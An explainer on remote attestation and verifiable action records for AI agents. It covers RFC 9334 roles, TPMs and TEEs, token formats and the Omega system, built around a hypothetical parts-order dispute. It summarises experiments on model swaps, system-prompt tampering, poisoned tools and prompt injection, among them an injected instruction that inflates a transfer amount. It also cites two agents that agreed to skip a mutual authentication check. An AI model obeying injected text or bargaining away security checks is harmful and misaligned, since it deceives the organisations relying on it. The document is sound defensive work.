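# Remote attestation and verifiable action records for trust between AI agents

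## What attestation tells one agent about another

Remote attestation lets one computer show another, over a network, what hardware and software it is running. The computer collects facts about its own state, signs them with a key that its operator cannot easily copy, and sends them to be checked. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, usually called RFC 9334, defines the common vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document that prescribes no message format. One of its examples is a bank whose systems refuse to transact with a machine that has not shown that it is in a good state.

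AI agents give remote attestation a new use. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) defines an agent as a program that repeatedly calls a large language model and a set of tools until its task is finished. Such agents now carry out transactions across company boundaries, mostly without continuous human supervision, according to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). The receiving company did not write the agent's software and does not control the machine it runs on. Attestation can give the company some information about that software at a given moment. The company also needs a verifiable record of what the agent then does, which is a signed statement of the action, the authority behind it and the outcome that an outsider can check later.

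### An order for parts

In a hypothetical case, a buyer's agent wants to order parts at 10 euros each from a supplier's agent at another company, with an independent checking service between them. At 10:00:00 the buyer's agent receives a nonce, an unpredictable number used once, which it must include in its reply so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one. At 10:00:02 the checking service issues a signed conclusion about the buyer's agent, valid for 300 seconds. At 10:02:00 the buyer enables a new tool on its agent. The order arrives at 10:04:00.

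Three weeks later the supplier says the order was for 4,000 parts, which makes 40,000 euros. The buyer says 400 parts and 4,000 euros.

The signed conclusion expired at 10:05:02, so it was still valid when the order came in. But it described an agent without the new tool and did not cover quantities.

### Four questions

The supplier has to find out who the caller is, what it is running, what it is allowed to do and, afterwards, what it did. These are separate questions, and it is easy to mistake good evidence on one for evidence on another.

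A certificate is a file in which an authority confirms that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular name. A caller who proves possession of the key has shown a right to the name. Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, notes that this kind of authentication gives no assurance about the software and hardware behind the name. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, point out that an agent can hold valid credentials while running a compromised model.

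In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured what each kind of check adds by simulating a federation of organisations whose agents ask one another for records. They ran 14 attacks, switching on the defences one layer at a time. In one attack, somebody replaces an agent's approved model with GPT-3.5-Turbo but leaves its key and certificate unchanged. The substitute does the agent's job, so nothing looks wrong from outside. Checks on keys and certificates stopped this attack in none of 75 trials, while a check that compared the running model with the approved one stopped it every time.

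Attestation does little to establish what the caller is allowed to do. In another of the attacks tested, an agent at one organisation told an agent at a second to mark a student as graduated in the second organisation's records. The calling agent was running exactly the approved software, so attestation gave no reason to refuse the improper request. With identity checks in place, the defences stopped 13% of attempts. Adding attestation brought this to 16%, a difference well within the experiment's noise. A rule that refuses any write requested from outside the organisation raised it to 71%.

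Attestation also cannot replace the certificate. Birkholz and colleagues describe a company that wants only its own laptops on its network. Every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer would pass the same appraisal, so the company also needs something specific to the device or its user.

The dispute over 400 or 4,000 parts concerns the last question, what the caller did. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, explains that even a perfect appraisal of the platform can't show whether an action was authorised, nor can a perfect record of the action show whether the platform was genuine. The supplier could have checked the buyer's certificate, software and spending limit and still have no evidence of the quantity ordered.

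The 100% detection rate in the model-swap experiment deserves some caution. All the organisations ran inside one process on one computer, and the attestation step simply compared model names, so it would catch any mismatch. No separate party could lie about the values. The result is good evidence that identity checks miss a swapped model, but weak evidence of how well attestation would work against a dishonest operator. Nguyen and Husain also released an installable package in which the caller's own machine reports what it is running, and they say it cannot detect a false report from a compromised machine.

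### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

Attestation proper is meant to deal with a machine that reports false information about itself. It uses two ordinary cryptographic techniques and one piece of special hardware.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common SHA-256 function. The same input always gives the same value, even the smallest change to the input gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a value. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of code, configuration or data, taken so that changes can be detected. A measurement identifies a program but does not show whether the program is secure.

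A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. The signature does not show that the message is true. If a machine's operator controls the private key, the operator can sign any measurement, so attestation needs a key that the operator cannot use freely.

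A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component, often a separate chip, that holds such a key together with a set of registers. Until the machine restarts, software can add to the main registers but cannot set them to a value of its choice. Each new measurement changes a register by the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order, and a program that starts late cannot erase the trace of one that started before it. On request the TPM signs the register values, and the signed result is a quote. The TPM does not inspect any software itself, though. As Birkholz and colleagues stress, some other component has to feed it the values. Typically the firmware measures the program that loads the operating system before starting it, that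 program measures the core of the operating system, and so on up. Nothing measures the first link in the chain, so somebody has to vouch for it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. If the isolation holds, even the computer's administrator cannot read or change what runs inside. Kurtz and Krawiecka name Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA as the most mature options for agents; all three protect entire virtual machines. The hardware supports a signed report on what was loaded, much as with a TPM, but a TEE also protects the loaded software from other programs on the machine.

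### Roles and messages in RFC 9334

Birkholz and colleagues describe attestation as a flow of messages between roles. One company or machine may hold several roles, and many do.

| Role | Holder in the parts order | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Endorser | Maker of the buyer's processor | Endorsement |
| Reference Value Provider | Publisher of the agent software | Reference Values |
| Verifier Owner | Company that runs the checking service | Appraisal Policy for Evidence |
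| Relying Party Owner | Supplier | Appraisal Policy for Attestation Results |
| Attester | Buyer's agent, with the machine under it | Evidence |
| Verifier | Independent checking service | Attestation Result |
| Relying Party | Supplier's agent | Its decision on the order |

Three parties give the Verifier what it needs before anybody places an order. The Endorser provides an Endorsement, a signed statement in which it vouches for the Attester's ability to measure and sign. This might be a manufacturer's certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the chip, which lets the Verifier tell a real chip's signature from an imitation. The Reference Value Provider supplies the values that the Verifier will compare with what it receives. These are often hashes of approved software, but they can also be a range or set of acceptable values. The Verifier Owner, typically an administrator,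 writes the Appraisal Policy for Evidence, which contains the rules for judging the information the Verifier receives.

The live exchange starts with the Attester. Birkholz and colleagues divide it into a Target Environment and an Attesting Environment, which measures the target's state and signs the result. In the example, the target is the agent program with its settings. The two environments must be isolated from each other, because a target that could tamper with its own measurement could falsely appear to be in any state. The Attesting Environment produces the Evidence, a set of claims about the target's state, each often just a name and a value.

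The Verifier checks the signature on the Evidence using the Endorsement, compares the claims with the Reference Values, and applies its policy. It then signs its conclusion, the Attestation Result, which may be a yes or no or a longer list of findings. The buyer's agent can pass this result to the supplier, or the supplier can get it from the Verifier, and the roles are the same either way.

The supplier's agent then applies the other policy, the Appraisal Policy for Attestation Results, which the supplier has written. It continues dealing with the buyer's agent only if the result is authentic and satisfies this policy. The supplier needs to recognise only the Verifier's signature, so it doesn't have to keep up with every chip maker's keys and formats.

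The two policies have different owners. The company behind the Verifier decides whether last month's firmware, for example, is acceptable, and the supplier decides whether an agent running it may order goods for 40,000 euros. RFC 9334 similarly distinguishes trust, "a choice one makes about another system", from trustworthiness, a quality of that system that can inform the choice. A Verifier can report on an agent's trustworthiness, but the supplier chooses whether to trust it. The supplier may reject an agent that passes every check if the company behind it pays late, or accept a small order from an agent that offers no Evidence.

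The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page, includes standardising formats for Evidence, results, Endorsements and Reference Values, but leaves formats for both appraisal policies out of scope. A supplier may therefore receive a result it can read but have no standard way to learn which rules produced it.

Sokolov remarks that hardware attestation shifts trust to other parties without removing the need for it. The supplier trusts the Verifier, and the Verifier trusts the chip maker and whoever provided the Reference Values. When the parties are strangers, the source of the Reference Values deserves scrutiny. In Nguyen and Husain's package, the certificate authority of the calling organisation, here the buyer, records the approved model, tools and prompt. A match then shows that the buyer's agent runs what the buyer approved, which could still be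 something the supplier would reject.

### What changes when the Attester is an AI agent

Kurtz and Krawiecka observe that for conventional software, when the code is fixed and its path deterministic, attesting the platform amounts to attesting the behaviour. This does not hold for an agent. Kasselman and colleagues describe the agent program as largely a loop that sends the model a context, receives its output, calls a tool, adds the result to the context and repeats. The context contains the user's request, a system prompt (the standing instructions), descriptions of the tools and the results of earlier steps. The hash of the loop can stay the same for months while everything that shapes the agent's next purchase changes.

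Otsuka and colleagues separate four things that people call an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent with its prompt and tools, the running process or container, and the authority delegated to the agent. The first three are parts of what the agent is running, while delegated authority concerns what it may do. In their view, most weaknesses arise in the configuration, because an attacker can inject instructions into a prompt or abuse a tool without touching the model. Credentials for the running process do not help much, since they authenticate the container but not its contents.

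The tool that the buyer enabled at 10:02:00 is a change of this kind. A quote over the firmware and operating system would show identical register values at 10:01 and 10:03. The change becomes visible only if somebody has arranged to measure the list of tools and takes a new measurement after the change. Memory raises the same difficulty less noticeably, because a document the agent read last week may influence today's order without an administrator altering anything.

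Many agents call a model on a provider's servers, so the machine that produces the Evidence is not the one that produces the model's output. Evidence from the buyer's machine alone can show which model the agent program is set to call, but not what the provider actually ran.

Several proposals expand what attestation measures. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) drafts standard claims about the integrity of model parameters and the provenance of training data. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a system that covers the platform, the agent's code, its models and the user's inputs. There is no agreement yet on which measurements are enough. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which an IETF working group adopted in 2026, does not require a particular form of evidence or verifier design.

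As Otsuka and colleagues put it, a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Even if the supplier had received a full and truthful account of the buyer's agent at 10:04:00, with the model, prompt, memory and tools all as approved, it would have had no assurance that the agent would order the quantity its owner wanted.

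The supplier's check can also fail because the Relying Party is itself an agent. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents were told to authenticate each other, but in one run they agreed to skip the check in one direction. The language models had apparently treated the policy as negotiable. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that decisions about attestation belong in deterministic code outside the model. For the supplier, this means that ordinary software has to apply the policy before the order reaches the model, because the buyer's agent can't persuade that software to skip the check.

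## Deciding which parts of an agent to measure

However strict its policy is, the supplier can check only the facts it receives, and most of those come from the buyer's Evidence. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which parts of the buyer's agent to measure. The candidates include the machine's firmware, the virtual machine, the agent runtime (the program that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls), the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the system prompt, the list of tools, and the policy that limits how the agent may use them.

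### One layer at a time

The lower layers are programs that start one another, and Birkholz and colleagues call such a system a layered Attester. Each layer measures the next before starting it, and the operating system can continue the chain by measuring an application such as an agent runtime. A layer normally makes no claims about itself, and it must not be able to alter the claims that the layer below has made about it. The lower layer therefore either signs those claims or stores them where the layer above cannot alter them.

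The registers of a TPM provide this kind of storage. For two layers with measurements m₁ and m₂, and a register that starts at zero, the rule new value = H(old value ‖ measurement) gives

r₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁)

r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ m₂) = H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂).

A toy hash function makes the effect easier to follow. It joins two two-digit numbers into a four-digit number and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the virtual machine's measurement is 12 and the runtime's is 34.

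| Case | After the first layer | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine (12), then runtime (34) | 0012 → 12 | 1234 → 70 |
| Same layers in the opposite order | 0034 → 34 | 3412 → 17 |
| Changed runtime (35) | 0012 → 12 | 1235 → 71 |
| Changed virtual machine (13) | 0013 → 13 | 1334 → 73 |

A change in either layer changes the final value, even when everything loaded afterwards is correct. The loading order also matters for security. If the register simply added up its measurements, the total would be the same whether a security policy loaded before or after the program it restricts.

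The toy function offers no security, because anybody can find another number with the same remainder. With SHA-256, an attacker who has altered the virtual machine would have to find a later measurement that returns the register to the expected value, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

The Verifier cannot identify which component changed from the final value alone. It also needs the list of individual measurements, usually called an event log. It can check the log by repeating the calculation and comparing the result with the signed value. The log does not need its own signature because altering it would change the result.

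Measurement can continue after the machine has started. Systemd, which manages start-up on many Linux systems, has four components that add measurements to the registers, and two of them run as ordinary programs after the operating system has loaded. An agent runtime could likewise extend a register whenever its tool list changed. This would have recorded the tool that the buyer enabled at 10:02:00.

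Registers are awkward for settings that change often, though. If the buyer had disabled the tool again a minute later, the register would have been extended twice and would no longer match its earlier value, even though the tool list was the same as before. The supplier mostly wants to know the current state, but the register reflects the whole history of changes. It seems simpler to report a separate hash of each of the agent's settings.

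### Weights, prompt, tools and policy

The remaining four candidates are mostly data, so the runtime or a layer beneath it has to hash them. A malicious runtime could report the approved hashes while using something else. Measuring the prompt is therefore of little use unless something also measures the runtime.

A hash of the weights identifies a model exactly, and any further training changes the hash. But companies often customize a model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights in a separate file, and a hash of the base model alone would not include those weights.

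A hash of the system prompt works well as long as the prompt is fixed. Nguyen and Husain tested an attack that appended a hidden instruction to an agent's system prompt. With no defence, the attack failed in 27% of trials because the model refused. Comparing the prompt's hash with the approved hash stopped the attack in every trial. If a prompt includes today's date, its hash changes every day, so the runtime would have to hash the fixed text separately and treat the date as input. The supplier also cannot read a prompt from its hash, so a match helps only if somebody the supplier trusts has read the text.

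Tools are harder to measure because a tool has a name, a description that the model reads, and code. An attack in the same experiment replaced a web-search tool with a poisoned version. The check raised the share of attempts stopped from 81% to 100%, but it identified the tool's code only by module and function name. Edited code under the same name might well pass, whereas a hash of the code would catch the change. If another company runs the tool as a service, the buyer's machine doesn't hold the code.

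A measured policy can reveal more about an agent's future behaviour than a measured prompt, because ordinary code can enforce a policy on every tool call, while the model may not follow its prompt. The supplier would need to know the policy's hash and know that the measured runtime contains the code that enforces the policy.

### A processor and a graphics processor

Large models usually run on a graphics processor (GPU), a separate device with its own memory and firmware. A virtual machine's measurements do not cover the GPU, and without further protection, whoever controls the host can read the GPU's memory.

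Birkholz and colleagues call a system made of several such parts a composite device. Each part produces its own Evidence. One part, the lead Attester, collects all the Evidence and sends it to the Verifier with a description of how the parts fit together. Their example is a large network router with several slots, where only the main slot can communicate with the Verifier.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* applies this idea to an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Software in a confidential virtual machine (one that serves as a TEE) checks the GPU's report on its identity, firmware version and security features, then opens an encrypted channel to the GPU. When a user asks for attestation, the software passes a hash of the GPU's report to AMD's security processor, which includes the hash in the report it signs for the virtual machine.

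Without the hash, the two reports would not be linked, and an attacker could substitute a report from a healthy GPU in another machine. However, the AMD hardware does not examine the GPU. Its signature shows only that the software supplied this hash, so the Verifier still depends on the software having checked the GPU it uses.

### A common format for the claims

A Verifier at another company must also be able to read the Evidence. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a general format, which the IETF published as RFC 9711, a Proposed Standard. An EAT is a signed set of named claims, such as a nonce, a serial number and the software's name and version.

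The standard separates manifests from measurements. The software's manufacturer writes a manifest, which the device passes on unchanged, while processes on the device produce the measurements. A manifest from the publisher of the buyer's agent would therefore show which tools came with the software, but only a measurement could show the tool added at 10:02:00.

The format represents layered and composite Attesters as submodules. A submodule without its own signing key relies on the surrounding token's signature to protect its claims. A submodule with a key supplies a complete signed token, which is nested inside the outer one to prevent the kind of substitution described for the GPU.

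The format does not guarantee that measurements were done well. Lundblade and colleagues require no particular level of security behind any claim, and an implementation may protect its key with software alone. A device can also take a measurement at start-up and sign it days later, so a fresh nonce proves only that the signature is recent.

RFC 9711 has no claims specific to AI models. Messous proposes thirteen in an individual draft from February 2026 that was due to expire in August. In the draft's example of a chain of trust, hardware measures the secure environment, and software in that environment measures the agent's model files and policy, so hardware measures none of the thirteen claims directly. The draft mostly does not specify who supplies each value, so the last column of the table below is inferred from what the claims describe.

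| Claim | Content | Measured or asserted |
|---|---|---|
| ai-model-hash | Hash of the weights and architecture | Software beneath the agent can measure it |
| model-arch-digest | Hash of the model's computational graph | Software beneath the agent can measure it |
| input-policy-digest | Hash of the policy on inputs | Software beneath the agent can measure it |
| ai-model-id | Name of the model | Agent's software or operator asserts it |
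| training-data-id | Name of the training dataset | Company that trained the model asserts it |
| training-geo-region | Countries the training data came from | Company that trained the model asserts it |
| dp-epsilon | Strength of the privacy protection used in training | Company that trained the model asserts it |
| data-retention-policy | How long the agent keeps data | Operator asserts it |
| owner-id | Person or organisation behind the agent | Operator asserts it |
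| capabilities | General functions of the agent | Operator asserts it |
| allowed-apis | Services the agent may call | Operator asserts it, unless measured code enforces it |
| allowed-slice-types | Parts of a 5G network the agent may use | Operator asserts it, unless measured code enforces it |
| ai-sbom-ref | Link to a list of software components, or the list's hash | Operator asserts it; the hash fixes the list, not what is installed |

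So ten of the thirteen are assertions, and measuring the running machine could not confirm the three about training. A Verifier that forwards these assertions in its signed result may make them look better supported than they are.

Messous describes a way for hardware to measure more of an agent. If the builder puts the agent's code and configuration into the image from which the secure environment starts, the hardware's launch measurement includes them. But changing the configuration then requires restarting from a new image.

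In the draft's most detailed example, the AI operator's key signs the part of the token that describes the agent. In the parts order, the operator is the buyer, who could sign a false model hash unless protected hardware restricts the use of that key.

The draft has no claims for the system prompt or tools, though it mentions them as possible future additions. Its security section is still empty. An EAT can carry private claims, and Nguyen and Husain's package uses the format for the model, tools and prompt. But receivers ignore claims they do not understand unless the application requires them, so the buyer and the supplier's Verifier would have to agree on such claims beforehand.

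### Omega: many agents in one protected machine

Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, covers most of these layers. It runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine and uses the processor's privilege levels to isolate them from the software that measures them. Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would be simpler, but each machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 on one host.

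A small monitor runs at the highest level and contains a software version of a TPM. The middle level holds the platform, which handles storage, networking and the GPU, and the orchestrator, which launches agents and checks their calls. The agents and the service that runs the model sit at the lowest level, each in its own sandbox. An agent cannot reach the memory of the monitor, the platform or the other agents, and it has to go through the platform to reach the network.

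The measurements follow the order in which the layers load. AMD's hardware measures the monitor before the machine starts. The monitor then loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the platform. Each of these steps extends the software TPM with a new measurement. Start-up continues only if the measurements match the expected values.

Measuring everything again for each request would be slow, so Omega uses what its designers call differential attestation. It works in stages:

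1. The user sends a nonce and receives the hardware's signed report, the GPU's report and the TPM measurements. Each user does this once.
2. When an application first runs, Omega hashes its code, models, adapters and policy, and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
3. For each request, Omega hashes only the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored hashes and the request's nonce in a new report.

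The final report therefore covers a particular transaction as well as the agent's configuration. For the parts order, it could link the buyer's instruction and the resulting order to a known model and policy, provided somebody had kept the texts that were hashed.

Omega's designers used Tamarin, an automated proof tool, to prove that a user who successfully verifies a report has a result from a genuine Omega instance. The proof assumes that the hardware's reports are sound, and it covers only the protocol, so the code could still contain mistakes.

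The performance tests used a server with two 96-core AMD processors and one H100 GPU. Over 100 runs, attestation took an average of 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model, 1.6 seconds for the agent, and about 0.2 seconds for the input and output together. Run one after another, these steps would take nearly 26 seconds, although stored reports can remove most of that. In the parts order, the two seconds between the nonce and the Attestation Result would not be enough to hash a model at these speeds. The buyer's Evidence would have to use a stored hash, which is reasonable only if nothing could have altered the weights since the hash was computed.

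The team also ran agents on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, using the small Llama 3.1 8B model. Each turn took 5% to 20% less time with Omega than with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent. Omega was on average 7% slower than non-confidential virtual machines and 36% slower than non-confidential containers, which are lighter packages that share one operating system. The 36% slowdown is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that Omega matches the performance of non-confidential deployments. The timings also exclude the time spent computing measurements. The memory savings look more convincing, since Omega needed less than a tenth of the memory of separate confidential machines, at least when the agents were idle.

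A more serious reservation is that the prototype did not yet use the privilege levels, and the team also tested it without the measured start-up. The team estimated that the separation would add at most 0.03% to the time for a task, based on how long it takes to switch between levels. That estimate may well be right, but the experiments do not show that the isolation works, and whether the measurements can be trusted depends on it.

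### When the model runs elsewhere

Omega can measure the model because it runs the model itself. An agent that sends its prompts to another company's model has no weights to hash. For this case, Messous suggests that the agent report the model's identifier, which the Verifier can match against an Endorsement from the provider.

A match shows that the provider vouches for a model of that name. The name would still match if the provider had answered the buyer's request with a cheaper model or changed the weights behind the name. The agent program could also report one model name and call a different model, through a bug or by design.

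The provider could do better by acting as an Attester itself. It would run the model in a TEE and supply a signed token about the weights, which the buyer's agent would include in its own Evidence. The architecture of Birkholz and colleagues allows this because the parts of a composite device may communicate over a network. The buyer would still need assurance that the request was answered by the attested machine and not by another one in the same data centre. Proving that a given model produced a given output requires other methods.

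### Memory and retrieved text

An agent's memory and the documents it retrieves can change every minute. The runtime can hash them, but the Verifier has nothing to compare the hash with, because nobody has approved that text in advance.

The program that manages the memory can still be measured. Omega encrypts each entry in an agent's long-term memory and numbers it with a counter that only goes up, so the platform can detect altered entries or a restored old copy. If the platform is genuine, an agent reads back what went into its memory, but the contents may already have been false or harmful when they went in, such as a false price or a planted instruction.

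Hashes of changing text are more useful afterwards. The supplier could have learned almost nothing from them at 10:04:00. But if the buyer had kept the documents its agent read before ordering, and the Evidence contained their hashes, an investigator could confirm that these were the same documents.

### An approved agent that reads hostile input

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The agent's model, prompt, tools and runtime all stay as approved, so every measurement still matches. Nguyen and Husain placed a hidden instruction in a set of advising notes. Their agents resisted it in 51% of trials with no defences and in 52% with identity checks, attestation and policy rules all in place. Resistance varied by model, with two of the five never resisting and another resisting 93% of the time.

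Omega tests five kinds of attack on the model GPT OSS 120B by putting malicious instructions into its context. About 98% of attempts succeeded without policies, and none succeeded when the orchestrator enforced policies outside the model. Each attack had a policy written for it, so the result shows that the enforcement works but is much weaker evidence of protection against unforeseen attacks. The poisoned context also still interfered with honest work when the policies were active. The model made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts under normal conditions, 71% with poisoned context, and 81% with both poisoned context and active policies.

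One of the attacks closely resembles the disputed order. A user asked the agent to transfer 125 dollars, and a hidden instruction told it to add 1,000 to the amount. The policy could not determine which amount was right, so it required the user to confirm the transfer. The reported attack success rate of zero therefore depends on the user noticing the error.

A hidden instruction on a product page could change an order for 400 parts to 4,000 in the same way, even if the agent had passed every check. Omega's policy language can limit the arguments of a tool call, so the buyer could cap its agent's orders at 500 parts, for example. If the Evidence included the hash of that policy, and the supplier knew which policy the hash stood for, the supplier would have good reason to ask the buyer about an order for 4,000 before shipping it.

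## Checking the Evidence and issuing a result

The Verifier checks that Evidence is genuine and recent. Without this check, Evidence that includes a cap of 500 parts does not help the supplier. In the parts order, the check takes two seconds.

### The steps of an appraisal

Birkholz and colleagues describe what goes into an appraisal but do not prescribe a procedure. For the buyer's agent, it could run as follows:

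1. The Verifier checks the signature on the Evidence. It follows the chain of certificates from the signing key to a trust anchor, a public key that it already holds and trusts, which here belongs to the maker of the buyer's processor. It also checks that no certificate in the chain has expired and that no issuer has revoked one.
2. It compares the nonce in the Evidence with the one sent at 10:00:00.
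3. It compares the claims with the Reference Values. The runtime's hash may have to equal a single value, the model's hash may have to appear in a list, and the firmware version may have to fall within a range. The Verifier can also check one claim against another.
4. It applies the Appraisal Policy for Evidence, which determines what each match or mismatch means. An unknown tool might lead to a warning under one policy and a rejection under another.
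5. It signs the Attestation Result and may add an expiry time.

*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample procedure for checking a machine with a TPM. If there isn't enough fresh, signed Evidence, the Verifier skips the remaining checks and issues a result with no findings. Otherwise it appraises the hardware first and stops if the hardware fails. This order makes sense because software measurements are worth little if they come from untrustworthy hardware.

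### Reference Values for an agent that changes every week

No single organisation knows all the approved values for the buyer's agent. The chip maker or cloud host can supply values for the firmware, the publisher of the agent software for the runtime, and the model's developer for the weights. Only the buyer knows which prompt and tools it has approved. If the publisher releases an update every Monday, the Verifier needs the new hashes before the first customer installs each update.

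The IETF's attestation working group is drafting formats for this. Its 2026 document list, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, includes the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), a compact binary format for Reference Values and Endorsements. A companion draft, CoSERV, defines queries that a Verifier can use to find and fetch both. The publisher could therefore hash each release, sign a CoRIM file containing the hashes, and make it available before shipping the software. CoRIM was at revision 10 in March 2026, and the group planned to split the draft to make it easier to read.

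Even with a common format, the Verifier has to update its reference values at the right time. If it fetches new values only at night, an agent that updates on Monday morning fails every appraisal until that night. Customers' agents that have not yet updated will fail if the Verifier drops the old values too soon. A policy can accept both the current release and the previous one, so that each release remains acceptable for 14 days. Somebody may find a serious flaw on the second day, so the publisher also needs a quick way to withdraw a value.

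The result of an appraisal after 10:02:00 would also depend on who supplies the Reference Values. If the buyer supplies them for its own tools, it can register the new tool list as soon as it enables the tool, and the Verifier will find a match. If the Verifier keeps its own list of reviewed tools, the new tool remains unknown until somebody reviews it. The supplier learns more from the second arrangement, but reviewing every customer's tools each week would be expensive.

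Project Veraison provides open-source Verifier software. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) uses a Veraison Verifier in its examples and lists three Veraison libraries as implementations of its result format. A company can inspect such code or run it itself, which makes an independent Verifier cheaper to set up. The software still needs Reference Values from somebody who knows the buyer's agent.

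### Four tiers and eight claims

"Attestation Results for Secure Interactions" (AR4SI), by Voit and colleagues, proposes a common vocabulary for results so that the supplier doesn't have to deal with the differences between chip makers' formats. The Verifier assigns each aspect of the Attester a whole number between −128 and 127, and that number places the aspect in one of four tiers.

| Tier | Standard values | Non-standard values | Meaning |
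|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, 1 | | The Verifier reaches no conclusion |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 | The Verifier supports this aspect |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 | The Verifier has found a reason for caution |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 | The Verifier considers this aspect untrustworthy |

Within the tier "none", 0 means the Evidence was insufficient, 1 means it contained something the Verifier could not evaluate, and −1 means the Verifier malfunctioned. If several values apply to one aspect, the Verifier must report one from the worst tier.

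The draft calls these eight aspects trustworthiness claims. They cover the identity of the particular machine, its hardware, its configuration, the programs in memory, the file system, the protection of memory from outside observers, the encryption of stored secrets, and the data the Attester receives from other systems. Voit and colleagues keep the number small because, with many similar claims, each Verifier would support a different selection, and every Relying Party would have to reconcile them.

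None of the eight claims is specifically about a model, a prompt or a list of tools. One Verifier might treat the tool enabled at 10:02:00 as an unrecognised object in memory, which is a warning with the value 33. Another might report it under configuration, so a supplier that checked only one of these claims could miss it.

The claim about data from other systems fits agents even less well. It earns an affirming value only if all essential data comes from other Attesters that have passed appraisal. Data from unattested sources results in a warning, so an agent that relies on ordinary web pages would get a permanent warning if the Verifier assessed this claim. The warning fairly reflects the danger of prompt injection, but a supplier that receives it about almost every agent will soon ignore it.

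### What the signed result contains

Fossati and colleagues use this vocabulary in a message format called EAR, a kind of Entity Attestation Token. In the parts order, the message would give the time of issue (10:00:02), the expiry time (10:05:02), and the developer and version of the Verifier's software. It would also contain a separate appraisal for each part of the Attester, such as the machine and the agent on it.

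Each appraisal has an overall tier, which can be no better than the worst tier among its individual claims. It normally lists those claims, and it can also include identifiers for the policies that the Verifier applied, so that the supplier or an auditor can look up the rules. The format does not carry the policies themselves, and Voit and colleagues leave it to the Verifier to publish how it reaches its conclusions.

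EAR has separate fields for claims that the Verifier has taken from the Evidence and claims that it has added during appraisal. This partly addresses the risk that a signed result makes the buyer's own assertions seem more credible. For example, the name of a training dataset would appear among the Attester's claims, so the supplier could see that the Verifier was only passing it on.

Neither draft was a finished standard in its latest revision. AR4SI reached revision 10 on 18 May 2026 and expires on 19 November unless renewed. Voit and colleagues (2025) published an earlier revision in August 2025, which lapsed in February 2026. In an older edition of its list, the working group scheduled the last call for comments within the group for November 2023. In the 2026 edition, it scheduled the call for April 2026. AR4SI's privacy and security sections still contain only placeholder text.

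EAR, a draft by Fossati and colleagues, reached revision 4 on 26 May 2026 and expires on 27 November. Its IETF page lists it as waiting for a referenced document. EAR takes its vocabulary from AR4SI, so further delay to AR4SI would probably delay EAR too. A supplier could use the two formats now but should expect them to change.

### Clocks, nonces and epoch identifiers

An old result can be genuine and still describe an agent that has since changed. Birkholz and colleagues compare three ways to determine how old Evidence or a result is.

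With synchronised clocks, the sender signs a timestamp and the receiver subtracts it from the current time. This needs no extra message, but every party needs a clock it can trust. Many trusted execution environments have no clock and must get the time from the surrounding machine, whose operator could falsify it. Ordinary clock errors also matter. A supplier whose clock was 90 seconds slow would accept the result in the parts order until 10:06:32.

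A nonce avoids the need for a shared clock, because the Verifier records when it sent the number. It requires an additional exchange of messages, and the Verifier has to store every nonce until the reply arrives. The nonce also doesn't date the individual claims, which may be much older than the signature.

Epoch identifiers are values that a distributor sends to all the parties at regular intervals. The Attester includes the latest one in its Evidence, and the receiver checks that it is recent. If the distributor sends a new identifier every minute on the minute, and the receiver accepts the current one and the one before it, Evidence signed at 10:00:01 counts as fresh until 10:02:00. The method is attractive for large groups because the receiver has to remember only a few identifiers, however many agents it deals with. But all the parties depend on the distributor and the network, and an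 attacker who can delay the identifiers can make old Evidence look current. Birkholz and colleagues note that detecting lost or reordered messages does not prevent this.

A nonce seems the best choice for two companies with no shared infrastructure. It requires one more exchange of messages, which matters little for an order that may be worth 40,000 euros.

### What "valid until 10:05:02" means

When the order arrived at 10:04:00, the result was 238 seconds old and had 62 of its 300 seconds left.

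If the supplier's clock does not agree with the Verifier's, the supplier can count from an event it observed itself. Suppose it forwarded the Evidence to the Verifier at 10:00:01 by its own clock. At 10:04:00, 239 seconds have passed, which is less than 300. The supplier would stop accepting the result at 10:05:01, one second early, because it started counting before the Verifier had signed.

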